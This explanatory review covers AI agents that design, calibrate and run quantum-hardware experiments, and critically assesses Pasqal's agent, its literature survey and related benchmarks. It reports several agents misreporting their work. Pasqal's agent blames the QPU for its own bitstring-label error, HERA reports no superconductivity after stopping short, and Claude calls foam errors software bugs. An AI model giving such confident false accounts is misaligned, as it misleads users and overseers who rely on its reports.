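The agent's explanation was plausible because blockade leakage does happen, and the program had a repair step for it. But real leakage depends strongly on distance. With a blockade radius of 10 µm, nearly all of it should come from pairs almost that far apart, and almost none from pairs 5 µm apart. Mixed-up labels produce apparent violations at any distance. Plotting violations against distance would probably have exposed the mistake. Emulating a small graph without noise might have exposed it too, if the emulated bitstrings went through the same faulty step.

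The mistake could have done more damage than the wrong observable in the second test, which the agent could correct using the existing bitstrings. Here each round depends on the one before, so if the program misreads the first set, it removes the wrong atoms and runs every later job on the wrong graph. Fixing the labels afterwards can't recover the colouring that the QPU would have produced, so the graph needs more QPU time.

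The repair step could also have hidden the problem, because it would have turned the scrambled sets into independent ones. The final colourings would still have been valid, though probably with more colours than necessary. A user who accepted the agent's diagnosis would have had a working program and a convincing reason to blame the QPU for the program's modest result.

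## How much of the published theory could be run this way?

A second, simpler agent judged that publicly available Pasqal machines could run the experiments proposed in 258 of the 526 theory papers it classified, or 49%. It checked each paper against five broad hardware rules instead of emulating the experiment.

### How the survey found its papers

On 23 May 2026, Dalyac and colleagues ran nine searches of abstracts on arXiv, where most physicists post preprints. Eight searches covered topics in Rydberg physics, such as phase transitions, optimisation and topology. The ninth looked for "Pulser", "Pasqal" or "FRESNEL" (Pasqal's name for several of its machines) and produced 1,188 of the 1,966 hits. Removing duplicates left 1,108 papers, and filtering out 475 that were off topic, including work on Fresnel optics, left 633.

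These counts are inconsistent. A single search should return each paper only once, so 1,188 hits should mean at least 1,188 different papers, not 1,108. Perhaps the agent counted all the hits but downloaded only some of them. The missing papers may not matter much, since many were probably about optics, but a reader can't reconstruct the collection from the published description.

The choice of searches also affects the share of papers that could be run. One search was for XY models and related interactions, which Pasqal's public machines lack, and its 204 hits probably lowered the share. The search for Pasqal's own products probably raised it. None of the nine searches targeted logic gates or error correction, so most papers on digital quantum computing are presumably missing. Including them would have lowered the share, because FC1 can't run gate circuits.

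### The five rules

The agent read the full text of each paper and applied these rules in order:

1. The proposal needs at most 100 atoms.
2. The same laser settings apply to all atoms.
3. The atoms interact through the Ising-type repulsion or the blockade.
4. The program measures the atoms only at the end.
5. Reading each atom as 0 or 1 is enough, without rotating the qubits first to reveal other properties of their state.

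A paper that meets all five counts as implementable. Otherwise, the first rule it breaks determines its label.

For example, the theory paper behind the main agent's second test, by Guo, Hu and Li, passes rules 2 to 5 because one laser drives every atom, the interaction is of the Ising type, and the order parameter can be calculated from ordinary bitstrings measured at the end. Rule 1 takes some judgment, because the largest lattice in the paper's calculations had 18 × 18 = 324 atoms, and a very literal reader would reject that as too big. But the patterns also exist on smaller lattices, and the main agent ran the experiment with 49 and 100 atoms, so a sensible reader would pass the paper.

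The five rules don't cover detuning, drive strength, atom spacing or program length, so a paper can pass them and still include work that can't be run. The main agent judged only one of the three phases clearly feasible because of FC1's detuning limit.

The Z3 pattern from the Harvard experiment is a clearer example of this gap. It meets all five rules because it takes 51 atoms, one laser, Ising interactions and plain readout, but FC1 would need far longer than its 6 µs limit to produce it. By these rules alone, the survey agent would have approved an experiment that the main agent correctly rejected. Dalyac and colleagues say the survey used back-of-the-envelope calculations, but none of the published rules requires a calculation of time or energy.

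### What the agent counted

| Result | Papers | Share of the 526 |
|---|---|---|
| Runnable as described | 225 | 42.8% |
| Runnable with modest changes | 33 | 6.3% |
| Needs XY or another non-Ising interaction | 141 | 26.8% |
| Needs control of single atoms | 87 | 16.5% |
| Needs more than 100 atoms | 17 | 3.2% |
| Needs measurements during the run | 9 | 1.7% |
| Needs rotations before readout | 5 | 1.0% |
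| Gives too little detail | 9 | 1.7% |

The "modest changes" can include choosing an observable, a pulse schedule or a range of parameters that the paper doesn't specify. "Modest" may be optimistic, since the main agent made a mistake in choosing the observable in its second test.

In an XY interaction, two atoms in different Rydberg states swap states, so an excitation can hop from one atom to another. Local addressing means controlling selected atoms without affecting the rest.

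XY interactions, which swap excitations between atoms, require storing the qubits differently. Pulser's documentation describes a mode in which both 0 and 1 are Rydberg states and microwaves drive the atoms between them. The interaction weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance makes it 8 times weaker, compared with 64 times for the Ising repulsion. Pasqal's *XY Hamiltonian* demonstrates the mode by emulating a mock device. With the values given there, two atoms 20 µm apart would completely swap an excitation in about 0.35 µs. The real machines Pasqal lists have only the Rydberg laser that acts on all atoms, so its cloud users currently have neither XY interactions nor local addressing.

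### 49% of what?

The preprint's abstract applies "nearly half" to all 633 papers, but the 258 runnable papers are only 41% of that total. The agent couldn't classify 107 papers because the PDF was unreadable or the description wasn't detailed enough. If all 107 were runnable, the share would be 58%, but that is unlikely because a paper too vague to classify would be hard to turn into an experiment.

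Dalyac and colleagues don't report that anyone checked a sample of the labels. The agent stored a justification for each one, with a pointer to the relevant section or figure, and the researchers say this allows an audit without a full manual review. But the preprint includes neither the justifications nor a list of the papers, so outsiders can't do that audit.

Even a fairly high error rate might barely change the total, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections offset each other. If the agent was wrong about 10% of the 258 papers it accepted and 10% of the 268 it rejected, the correct number would be 259. But about 26 papers on the list of runnable proposals wouldn't belong there, which matters more than the total to a researcher looking for something to try. If 10% of the acceptances were wrong and all the rejections were right, the share of runnable papers would fall to 44%. Checking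 100 random papers by hand would be enough to measure an error rate of around 10% to within about 6 percentage points.

### What would new hardware unlock?

Each label in the survey records only the first rule a proposal breaks, so the survey can't show exactly which capabilities would open up the most literature, though Dalyac and colleagues write that it "quantifies exactly" this. For example, a proposal for 150 atoms with XY interactions counts as too big, but a larger machine would also need XY interactions to run it.

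Each number in the table is therefore the most papers that one new capability could make runnable by itself. The 141 papers in the XY row may include some that also need measurements during the run or rotations before readout. Rule 3 also rejects arrays with two species of atom, which an XY mode wouldn't provide. But more than 141 papers may need XY interactions, because any that also need local addressing are in the row for single-atom control. If the agent had recorded every broken rule, Dalyac and colleagues could have calculated the gain from any upgrade or combination of upgrades.

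Pasqal plans to add some local addressing. It announced that its next machine, Vela, would have more than 256 qubits and "local detuning", which lets the user set the detuning of each atom separately. Pasqal's *Quantum Computers* page lists Vela with 200+ qubits, orders in 2026 and deliveries from 2027. Local detuning should help with some of the 87 papers, though others may need the separate ability to drive selected atoms. Neither page mentions XY interactions, which account for the largest group of rejected papers.

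The limit of 100 atoms may already be too strict for SA1, which, according to Zawya, outside organisations can use through Pasqal's cloud. Some of the 17 "too big" papers might fit today. However, Pasqal's list of machines gives a maximum of 200 traps per layout, with atoms filling at most 45% of them, or 90 atoms. The main agent's 100-atom run on FC1 exceeded that number, so the list is probably out of date.

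### A simulation with 256 atoms

Pasqal's own physicists have gone well beyond 100 atoms. In *Exploring the Relaxation Landscape of a 2D Quantum Magnet*, Mendes-Santos, Vovrosh and colleagues (2026), including Dalyac, Dauphin and Henriet, used 256 atoms in a 16 × 16 square to study how a magnet settles after a sudden change. They started with all the atoms in the ground state, turned on the laser at a constant strength, and measured how the atoms' states became correlated over about 2 µs.

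The team changed the spacing to vary the ratio $h_x/J$, where $h_x$ is half the Rabi frequency and $J$ is a quarter of the interaction between neighbours. At a ratio of 2.5, the correlations quickly reached the values expected in thermal equilibrium. At 6, they stayed on a plateau above those values. At 3.5, they approached equilibrium unexpectedly slowly, and the team doesn't yet have a clear explanation.

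The experiment used the ordinary Ising interaction, but the plateau at strong drive follows an XY model. Let $\sigma^z$ be +1 for an excited atom and −1 for an unexcited one, and let $\sigma^y$ be a related quantity that plain readout doesn't reveal. A strong drive keeps turning each into the other:

$$\sigma^z \;\to\; \sigma^z\cos(2h_xt) + \sigma^y\sin(2h_xt)$$

The interaction contains the product of $\sigma^z$ for two atoms. Over a full rotation, the squared cosine and squared sine both average to ½, and the mixed terms average to zero:

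$$\sigma_i^z\sigma_j^z \;\to\; \tfrac12\left(\sigma_i^z\sigma_j^z + \sigma_i^y\sigma_j^y\right)$$

This is an XY interaction along different axes, so a user can imitate some XY physics on a machine that has only the Ising interaction. The imitated interaction still weakens with the sixth power of the distance, and the method works only if the drive is much stronger than the interaction. It would therefore probably make few of the 141 papers possible to run.

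The experiment fails only one of the survey's five rules, the size limit. The team also ran an 8 × 8 version, which would pass all five, and their exact simulations show all three types of behaviour on a 5 × 5 array. Users can often shrink an array to fit the size limit, but they usually can't remove local addressing from a proposal that depends on it.

The 256-atom experiment is therefore mainly relevant to the 100-atom limit, which affects at most 17 papers. Pasqal's list for cloud users has no 256-atom machine, and Mendes-Santos and colleagues don't say that outsiders can use theirs. Some outside physicists have worked with 256 atoms as Pasqal's co-authors, including a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory that co-wrote *One-to-one quantum simulation of the low-dimensional frustrated quantum magnet TmMgGaO4* (Leclerc, Julià-Farré and colleagues, 2026).

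More atoms would also make the agent's usual checks harder. Mendes-Santos and colleagues compared the slow case with three classical methods, including the agent's own emulator, emu-mps. For 256 atoms, the methods' predictions agreed for only about 0.6 µs. After that, the agent would have no reliable prediction to compare with the QPU's results.

### Would the signal survive the noise?

Dalyac and colleagues acknowledge that each of the 258 proposals would still need adapting to the machine, with observables that can withstand noise. Yet they conclude that users could "immediately" explore about half of the analysed papers, which the survey doesn't establish.

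Noise can weaken a signal well before a program reaches the 6 µs limit. On the machine that Mendes-Santos and colleagues used, a single atom keeps its quantum state for about 10 µs. But in their test with 25 interacting atoms, noise was already weakening the correlations after roughly 1 µs. A proposal that needs the full 6 µs could meet all five rules and still produce no measurable signal.

Whether a proposal could be run also depends on what it measures. The team's machine misread about 1% of atoms in one state and 3% in the other, so if half of 100 atoms were excited, only about 13% of shots would be free of reading errors. The team could correct for these errors when averaging over single atoms or pairs. The errors would be a much bigger problem for a proposal that depends on the exact state of all 100 atoms, which Rule 5 also accepts.

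Without using any QPU time, Pasqal could draw 30 of the 225 directly runnable papers at random, put them through the main agent's noisy emulation, and estimate how many of the 225 would keep a measurable signal. The test would be most reliable for small arrays. The preprint follows only one theory proposal all the way to the QPU, the one by Guo, Hu and Li.

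## What have other AI agents done on quantum hardware?

In early 2026, before Pasqal's agent, a self-published project linked to Delft University of Technology used an agent to go from a published paper to runs on real quantum computers, with machines from Delft, IBM and the Finnish company IQM. Other agents work closer to the hardware, calibrating chips, tuning lasers or measuring experimental devices that aren't computers. Several of the teams behind these agents compared them with an expert doing the same job, but Dalyac and colleagues did not.

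### Jobs sent to a finished machine

A cloud customer gets a quantum computer that its operator has already tuned and tested, and only has to send it programs. The Pasqal agent works at this level, and so does the agent in the Delft project. The user describes an experiment in English, and Claude Code writes a circuit and submits it through a connector that offers the quantum computer to the model as a tool. Quantum Vibecoding's *Can AI support quantum computing work?* gives the example of a Bell state, a simple entangled state of two qubits. One gate, H, puts the first qubit into a superposition, and a CNOT links it to the second:

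$$|00\rangle \;\xrightarrow{\;H\;}\; \frac{|00\rangle+|10\rangle}{\sqrt2} \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{CNOT}\;}\; \frac{|00\rangle+|11\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

The two qubits should then always give the same reading, so any mismatch reveals an error.

According to Quantum Vibecoding's *Methodology*, the project's only user typed 349 substantive prompts and wrote no code by hand. *Three Chips, One Suite* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ran about 105 jobs on Delft's nine-qubit Tuna-9, the 20-qubit IQM Garnet and the 133-qubit IBM Torino. The project reported all these figures itself.

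The closest precedent for Pasqal's work is a "replication agent" that the user also had Claude Code build, which extracts a paper's claims and tests them one at a time. *AI agents replicate quantum papers on real hardware* reports that 93% of 27 claims from six papers passed, which would be 25 claims. But a pass is not always a full replication, because some of the reproductions only check the underlying mechanism on a small scale, as *Testing Published Quantum Results* explains. The user had asked for papers that used two to nine qubits and gave enough detail to repeat the experiments, though one of the six had used 127 qubits and the agent repeated it with nine.

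In one of the best results, the agent calculated the energy of a hydrogen molecule on IBM's machine to within 0.22 kcal/mol of the exact value, using a single method that corrects for readout errors. Chemists usually count an error below about 1 kcal/mol as accurate. Adding two more correction methods increased the error to 10 kcal/mol. This comparison was possible because an ordinary computer can calculate the exact energy of a hydrogen molecule. For a molecule whose energy is unknown, the same corrections would have given several plausible values and no way to choose between them.

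The user contributed mainly by questioning the results. When told to act like a sceptical reviewer, Claude Code found that its own code for the CNOT gate was broken, so every Bell state it had calculated was wrong. An energy error of 1,400 kcal/mol came from a gate on the wrong qubit. The user also asked which digit of a bitstring belonged to which qubit, because the wrong order produces plausible energies without triggering an error. A mix-up of this kind caused the false hardware diagnosis in Pasqal's third test.

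The same user was new to quantum programming and at one point asked Claude Code what a Hamiltonian was. So a non-specialist can catch some serious errors, at least on problems small enough to check against an exact answer.

The tool from Nouhaila Innan's team in Abu Dhabi writes code, but people run the programs. Zhang reports that it cut some four-day jobs to one day. He doesn't name the tool, but it is probably the one described in *PennyCoder* (Basit, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which Innan co-wrote. The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMA family and trained it on 3,347 examples of code for PennyLane, a library for gate-based quantum programs.

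They used a cheap form of training called low-rank adaptation. It leaves each of the model's large weight matrices $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + AB$$

Here $A$ has eight columns and $B$ has eight rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The finished model can run on the user's own computer, so a laboratory doesn't have to send unpublished work to an outside company.

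The model solved 117 of 264 test tasks, up from 89 before the training. It failed all three tasks on compilation and noise, the ones closest to real hardware. In another example, Basit and colleagues asked for a program that learns whether to move left or right. The code runs, but it never passes the current position to the quantum circuit, so the choice can't depend on the position. Someone has to read the code or test the program's behavior to notice this. The group reported the three-day saving from its own experience, without a timed comparison.

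### Calibrating superconducting chips

The chips in the Delft project use superconducting qubits, small circuits that work at a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Unlike rubidium atoms, which are all identical, these circuits differ slightly from one another. Before a chip can run any program, someone has to find each qubit's frequency and the strength of the microwave pulse that flips it from 0 to 1. The flip succeeds with probability $\sin^2(\theta/2)$, where the angle $\theta$ is proportional to the pulse strength and should be exactly $\pi$. If the pulse is 5% too strong, the flip fails about 0.6% of the time, and such errors add up over a long program.

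K-agents, a 2024 system by Shuxiang Cao and colleagues at Oxford, uses language models to run quantum computing experiments. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system divides a written procedure into stages, each with one experiment and a plain-English rule for choosing the next stage. Some agents write the code and others judge the resulting graphs. The design keeps the model's input short because the models of the time got worse as the input grew. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best at turning instructions into code.

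The team used three neighbouring qubits on the 16-qubit Oxford chip. The researchers deliberately set one qubit's parameters wrong, and the agents corrected them. When one measurement showed too few oscillations to determine a frequency, the agents repeated it over a longer time. They then searched for three hours, with a limit of 100 experiments, and found a drive frequency and strength that entangled two qubits. The language models cost less than $5 for this search. Cao and colleagues plotted the agents' choices on a map of the same settings, which was made in an overnight run and not shown to the agents. Finally, in response to an instruction in English, the agents prepared and measured an entangled state of all three qubits, $(|000\rangle+|111\rangle)/\sqrt2$.

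People had supplied most of the strategy. They wrote the procedures, the code for each type of experiment and the success criteria, with example graphs. They also provided the rule of thumb for the search, which was to drive harder or move closer to the qubit's own frequency after a success, and to do the opposite after a failure.

In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), a group in Beijing, tested a calibration agent on a 112-qubit chip. They ran Claude Code with a version of Qwen, an open Chinese model, in place of Claude, and had trained this version on records of supervised calibrations. Before the test, they built up a library of skills in stages, first on a one-qubit chip, where an expert reviewed every result, and then on a 16-qubit chip, where the agent asked for help only when it met an unfamiliar error.

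The comparison with an expert on the same chip uses two lifetimes. $T_1$ is how long a qubit stays excited, and $T_2$ is how long a superposition keeps its phase.

| | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits with a valid $T_1$ | 108 of 112 | 112 of 112 |
| Qubits with a valid $T_2$ | 102 of 112 | 110 of 112 |
| Median $T_1$ | 96.2 µs | 95.7 µs |
| Median $T_2$ | 7.9 µs | 14.4 µs |
| Time for the whole chip | 4.7 hours | 18–24 hours (estimate) |
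| Time for 16 of the qubits | 0.6 hours | 3.8 hours |

The estimate of the expert's time seems fair. At the pace measured on 16 qubits, the whole chip would take an expert about 27 hours.

The agent did worse on $T_2$. Each qubit has a magnetic setting at which its frequency is least sensitive to disturbance, and the agent got close to this setting but didn't find it exactly. Xu and colleagues correctly call this a choice of operating point and not a defect of the chip, but finding a good operating point is part of calibration, and qubits run at the agent's settings would lose phase information almost twice as fast. They also report no significant difference in $T_2$ on the 16-qubit subset, which is hard to reconcile with the medians for the whole chip, though sixteen qubits may be too few to show the difference.

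"Zero human intervention" here means that nobody steered the software during the run. People still reconnected cables by hand, and the 4.7 hours include that time. The agent calibrated only single-qubit operations and left two-qubit gates, which most quantum algorithms need, for future work.

A model trained for one job may keep following its old workflow after its instructions change. The team gave their models new instructions for a different 16-qubit chip. The model they had chosen followed these in all six sessions, but a smaller model with the same kind of training ignored them and reproduced the old workflow word for word.

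Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a general model with no special training. In *Case Study*, Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5.6 Sol to their laboratory software through Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code. The chip had six separate qubits that nobody had measured before. The agent located all six resonators, the circuits that researchers use to read the qubits.

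In the best-known result, the agent made ten target measurements on each of the four fixed-frequency qubits, and the researchers had to step in to improve only four of these 40 measurements. The other two qubits had adjustable frequencies, and the one described in detail was much harder for the agent. Its frequency follows a curve as the magnetic field changes, and the signal is faint over much of the range. The agent accepted one scan as good enough although the curve had probably left the scanned window at the edges. After a researcher pointed this out, the agent found the missing parts. Once it had good starting values, it supervised 200 measurements overnight, over twelve hours.

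The Beijing agent was about six times faster than the expert on the 16-qubit subset, but Yankelevich and colleagues say their agents generally take longer than experienced researchers. Xu and colleagues attribute their agent's speed to continuous operation and quick diagnosis. They had also prepared the agent on a smaller chip of the same design, whereas the MIT agent had only the design targets for its chip. At MIT, a measurement can take several minutes and has to finish before the next starts, so running more agents in parallel wouldn't speed up work on a single chip.

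The MIT agent still saves people time. Beatriz Yankelevich, a graduate student in the group, checks overnight runs from her phone, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026). The group now uses agents routinely on chips of this type. This took several months of work on the instructions, which include lists of common physical reasons for failure and example graphs of good and bad measurements. The MIT authors ran the experiments, while OpenAI's authors advised on the software and commented on the text.

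### Keeping a laser at the right frequency

Like Pasqal, the American company QuEra builds neutral-atom computers. Its AI project concerned the computers' lasers, which cloud customers never adjust. A feedback system called a lock holds each laser at an exact frequency. If a vibration or temperature change breaks the lock, the machine stops until someone restores the lock. The laser can also settle at the wrong frequency and still look locked, so recovery must include checking the absolute wavelength.

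QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude (the company doesn't name the version) wrote a program to do this. Claude worked on a real laser system set up for testing. It proposed a recovery, tried it, read the instruments and revised the code, often overnight.

The model connected to the instruments through the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic began developing with the Janelia research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Under this standard, each device comes with driver software that shows the model what it can read and change. The driver also enforces safety limits, whatever commands the model sends.

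The engineers then disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each. The program restored the correct frequency in 695 of the 700 trials. Most recoveries took less than six seconds and the hardest took about 10 to 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. QuEra attributes the five failures to a problem with the test equipment, and the program correctly reported each one. The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency by itself 43 times during the project, which tested the program on disturbances the engineers hadn't chosen. The program restored the correct frequency every time.

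The finished program runs without a language model, so its behavior doesn't change with a model's varying answers. Engineers can read it. They could also test it 700 times, whereas Dalyac and colleagues ran one campaign per task.

People set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof. A laser specialist stopped the agent more than once from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't. According to QuEra (2026), four specialists had earlier spent two to three weeks on a recovery script that could handle only the faults they had thought of. The new program may not have been quicker to develop, since the company says setting up the pilot also took weeks. The agent saved time afterwards, when it worked out the settings for a second laser wavelength in one unattended night.

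The agent also adjusted the lock itself, which has twelve interacting settings. Before this, the lock had failed about 1.6 times an hour when left unattended. With the new settings, it ran for roughly 19 hours without failing, whereas at the old rate it would have failed about 30 times. Measurements with an independent instrument showed that the agent's settings produced as little noise as a specialist's over most of the frequency range. The agent's settings also suppressed a disturbance near 220 kHz that the specialist had missed.

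All of this happened on the test system, and QuEra plans to use the recovery program on working machines next. Anthropic describes the agent as controlling lasers "inside its quantum machines", which overstates the project's progress. Both companies have an interest in making the project look good, because QuEra is one of the first partners for Anthropic's new standard.

Anthropic also reports that Claude made the opposite mistake from the Pasqal agent, which wrongly blamed the hardware. When researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used the standard to test protein samples, Claude treated errors caused by foam as software bugs until the researchers explained the cause.

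### Measuring devices made of graphene

HERA, an agent from Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory, measures experimental electronic devices, not quantum computers. It is the most carefully tested agent described here. It runs on Claude models in Claude Code, with software tools and a library of 29 "recipes" from the laboratory's physicists. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, first asked it to determine how the carbon sheets are stacked in two graphene devices. Three sheets, for example, can be stacked in the order ABA or ABC, and the order affects how the device conducts electricity.

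In a magnetic field $B$, the resistance of such a device rises and falls at regular intervals of $1/B$. ABC stacking should give one frequency $F$, and ABA should give two. The number of oscillations visible in a measurement between the fields $B_{\min}$ and $B_{\max}$ is

$$N = F\left(\frac{1}{B_{\min}} - \frac{1}{B_{\max}}\right)$$

If the lower frequency is 2 tesla, a scan from 2 to 8 tesla would cover only 0.75 of an oscillation, too little to recognise. A scan starting at 0.5 tesla would cover 3.75 oscillations.

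HERA ran into this problem on the three-sheet device. Its first scan showed only one frequency, which could have suggested ABC. But the recipes contain a rule that a feature counts as absent only if the measurement could have detected it, so HERA also measured the effective mass of the charge carriers, which pointed to ABA. The operator then asked for a finer scan, which revealed the second frequency.

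An expert had already measured both devices and kept the answers sealed from HERA and its operator. HERA's results matched the expert's on both. It needed no help with the four-sheet device, but with the three-sheet device it stopped because of an unexpected leakage current and waited more than eleven hours for permission to continue.

Two correct answers are not much evidence by themselves. There were two possible orders for one device and three for the other, so random guessing would get both right one time in six. Both devices also had the most stable order, so always naming that one would have matched the expert too.

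Gomez and colleagues tested HERA's reasoning by repeating the four-sheet measurement with and without the recipes, leaving the software tools in place. With the recipes, both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 found the correct order. Without them, Opus 5 got it wrong. Fable 5 got it right, but the expert rejected two of its four lines of evidence. Both models still planned reasonable measurements, but they didn't have enough data to support their conclusions.

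Dalyac and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison for Pasqal's skills. If the HERA result carries over, Claude Code might still write a working program without the skills, and they would matter more for deciding whether the measurements prove anything. Even with the skills, the Pasqal agent chose an observable that couldn't identify the pattern.

HERA also made a serious mistake in a further project, in which Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models in Pasqal's agent, searched a different graphene device for superconductivity. It stopped just short of the electric field at which superconductivity begins and concluded that there was none. After a single message pointing out that the device allowed stronger fields, HERA found the superconductivity. The expert then added an instruction to search the whole accessible range before reporting a negative result, and later sessions succeeded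 without help. Pasqal's agent had similarly stopped early when it judged the 2/3 pattern infeasible after considering only one blockade ratio.

Anthropic helped fund this research but had no role in its design or analysis. The Stanford team published the instructions, data and full transcripts of every session, so outsiders can count and classify the human corrections, which they can't do for the 43 exchanges in Pasqal's second test.

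### What was new in Pasqal's work

By July 2026, Delft's replication agent had worked from papers to run experiments on commercial quantum computers, and the Beijing group had used skills in Claude Code. Pasqal's work was new because its agent turned a document into a physics experiment on a commercial neutral-atom machine in analog mode.

This step is harder for an agent than repeating a circuit, which software can translate for almost any gate-based machine. The theory paper in Pasqal's second test contained no program, so the agent had to design one.

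The Delft agent repeated experiments that other people had already run on quantum hardware, as the Pasqal agent did in its first test. The original papers supply the procedure and the expected measurements. An ordinary computer could also check the Delft circuits exactly, since nine qubits have only 512 amplitudes. It can't do that for the 100 atoms in Pasqal's second test, so an error there is harder to notice.

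The second of Pasqal's three tests is therefore the most likely to be new, although the agent also needed the most help with it. The patent test used another kind of source, but its prompt already summarised the method.

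## How often do such agents succeed in controlled tests?

The best of 17 AI agents tested on QIQCBench, a set of quantum engineering tasks, passed 78% of its attempts, and the worst passed 3%. Guo and colleagues (not the Guo behind the triangular-lattice theory) published the benchmark in September 2026. Pasqal's agent wasn't among the 17, but one of them also ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, though without Pasqal's skills.

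### A simulated laboratory with a hidden grader

Experts wrote the 49 tasks in QIQCBench. Thirty-nine are pass-or-fail, seven rank agents by the quality of their designs, and three only test the software. The tasks include calibrating qubits, compiling programs for neutral-atom machines and working out an unknown Hamiltonian from measurements.

The agent works in a virtual laboratory called Quantum-Harbor. It gets an objective, a description of the hardware and a lab notebook, and it has three hours and a limited budget for experiments. The simulated quantum computer runs in a separate environment, so the agent can't see its true noise levels or qubit lifetimes. The agent can only submit jobs and receive raw data such as bitstrings, much as a Pasqal customer does.

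Quantum-Harbor logs every experiment. If the answer is a number, the grader recalculates it from the logged measurements, so an agent that copies a qubit's lifetime from the notebook without measuring it should fail. If the answer is a calibration or a design, the grader tests it on fresh simulated data.

The experts also built in traps like those in real laboratories, such as outdated notebook entries. The pass rates therefore apply to difficult jobs, and agents probably do better on routine ones.

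### The trap in the lattice-surgery task

One of the tasks concerns error correction, which stores one "logical" qubit in a patch of many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures some of these qubits. The results, called the syndrome, give clues to any errors without revealing the stored information, and a program called a decoder uses them to work out which errors most likely occurred. A patch of distance $d$ can correct any $(d-1)/2$ errors, or one error at distance 3 and two at distance 5.

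The simulated chip has 114 superconducting qubits. They form three distance-3 patches, a region for joining them, and a distance-5 patch that only stores information. The machine performs a CNOT gate between logical qubits by merging patches and splitting them again, a technique called lattice surgery. The agent must tune the decoder for both storage and the CNOT.

The notebook contains measurements from separate patches and a recommendation to reuse the resulting decoder calibration for the CNOT. But merging the patches makes errors along the seam occur together, which measurements on separate patches can't show.

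Suppose two errors at the seam each have a probability of 1%. If they were independent, both would occur in 0.01% of cycles. The same syndrome might also fit a single error elsewhere that has a probability of 0.1%, so a decoder with the old calibration would choose the single error. If merging raises the pair's probability to 0.5%, the pair is five times as likely as the single error, and the decoder is wrong in five out of six such cases.

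The strongest agents measured the merged patches instead of relying on the notebook. To pass, the decoder had to keep the storage error below 0.1% per cycle. Its CNOT error over eight test circuits also had to average below 17.5% and stay below 18.5% on every circuit. On fresh data, the best run had a storage error of 0.0665% per cycle and an average CNOT error of 13.1%.

### Most failures were unfinished attempts

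Each system tried the 39 pass-fail tasks three times, for a total of 1,989 attempts. The counts that Guo and colleagues report imply these outcomes:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 479 | 24% |
| No answer submitted | 937 | 47% |
| Failed the scientific checks | about 309 | 16% |
| Broke the submission rules | about 264 | 13% |

Seven of the systems used up their budget without submitting an answer in more than 60% of attempts. Among attempts that produced an answer, the pass rate was 46%. Many of the agents that ran out of time were still running experiments. A longer limit would probably have helped, and having a person tell the agent to stop and report might have helped even more.

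All but two of the 39 tasks were solved by at least one system. In one of the two unsolved tasks, the agent had a fixed budget for measuring a 60-qubit circuit with six adjustable parameters. It could choose which settings to measure, and then had to predict the correlations between all 1,770 pairs of qubits at 40 new settings. Agents often used much of the budget on uninformative measurements.

The systems were also inconsistent. In 249 combinations of system and task, the system passed at least once, but it passed all three times in only 34% of them. Given the total of 479 passes, about 85 combinations must have had three passes, 60 had two and 104 had one. From these numbers it is possible to estimate how often a success would repeat. For each pass, the calculation takes the share of the other two attempts that also passed:

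$$\frac{85\times 3\times 1 \;+\; 60\times 2\times \tfrac12 \;+\; 104\times 1\times 0}{479} \approx 0.66$$

When a system had succeeded at a task once, another attempt by the same system at that task therefore succeeded about two times in three. This average includes strong and weak systems, and the strong ones were probably more reliable. It is still a reason for caution about Pasqal's results, because Pasqal ran only one campaign per task.

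Simulation and many-body physics, the category closest to Pasqal's two physics tests, was the hardest. The top three systems passed 64% of their attempts in it, and the other fourteen passed 4%. These tasks are only roughly comparable to Pasqal's, because some require the agent to discover an unknown Hamiltonian, whereas Pasqal's agent knew the Hamiltonian and had to find settings that would produce a particular pattern.

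The same three systems led in the seven design tasks. Only 125 of the 357 designs met the minimum requirements there.

### How did Pasqal's models do?

Guo and colleagues plot a pass rate for every system but give numbers in the text only for the best and the worst. In a headline, 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) put GPT-5.6 and Opus far ahead of the rest. Opus 4.8 was the only Opus model tested, so it was probably among the top three. "Far ahead" fits the many-body category better than the overall ranking, in which Guo and colleagues found a steady decline and no clear groups. Fable 5, the other model in Pasqal's agent, wasn't tested.

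*ORBIT-Q* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) set 12 research-level programming tasks, including one that samples from a 7 × 7 two-dimensional circuit. Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed nine of them, and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, completed ten. Two of Opus 4.8's three failures occurred because its cybersecurity safeguards halted the work while it was exploring a local software library.

Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford, covers 70 workflows from many sciences. Claude Opus 5 solved the most, at 30.0%, while Fable 5 solved 21.4% and Opus 4.8 solved 10.5%. The difference between 75% on the other benchmark and 10.5% on this one shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of tasks.

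QIQCBench has three main limitations as a guide to real laboratories:

- All the tasks ran on simulated hardware, although Quantum-Harbor can also connect to real machines.
- The harnesses differed. The Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, the OpenAI models in Codex, and the other twelve in a program called OpenCode. Some of the difference between systems may therefore come from the harness.
- Guo and colleagues report no human results. They required every task to have a solution that a competent experimentalist could find, but they don't say how often an expert would find it in three hours.

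### Running an experiment is easier than interpreting it

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that agents are much better at taking measurements than at drawing conclusions from them. For *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, they rebuilt 37 real experiments on materials such as graphene and superconductors as virtual instruments. Ten combinations of model and harness tried each experiment five times, and met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement but only 28–46% of those for analysis. Mistakes in operating the instruments caused about 1.5% of the lost marks, while errors in quantitative analysis caused 36%.

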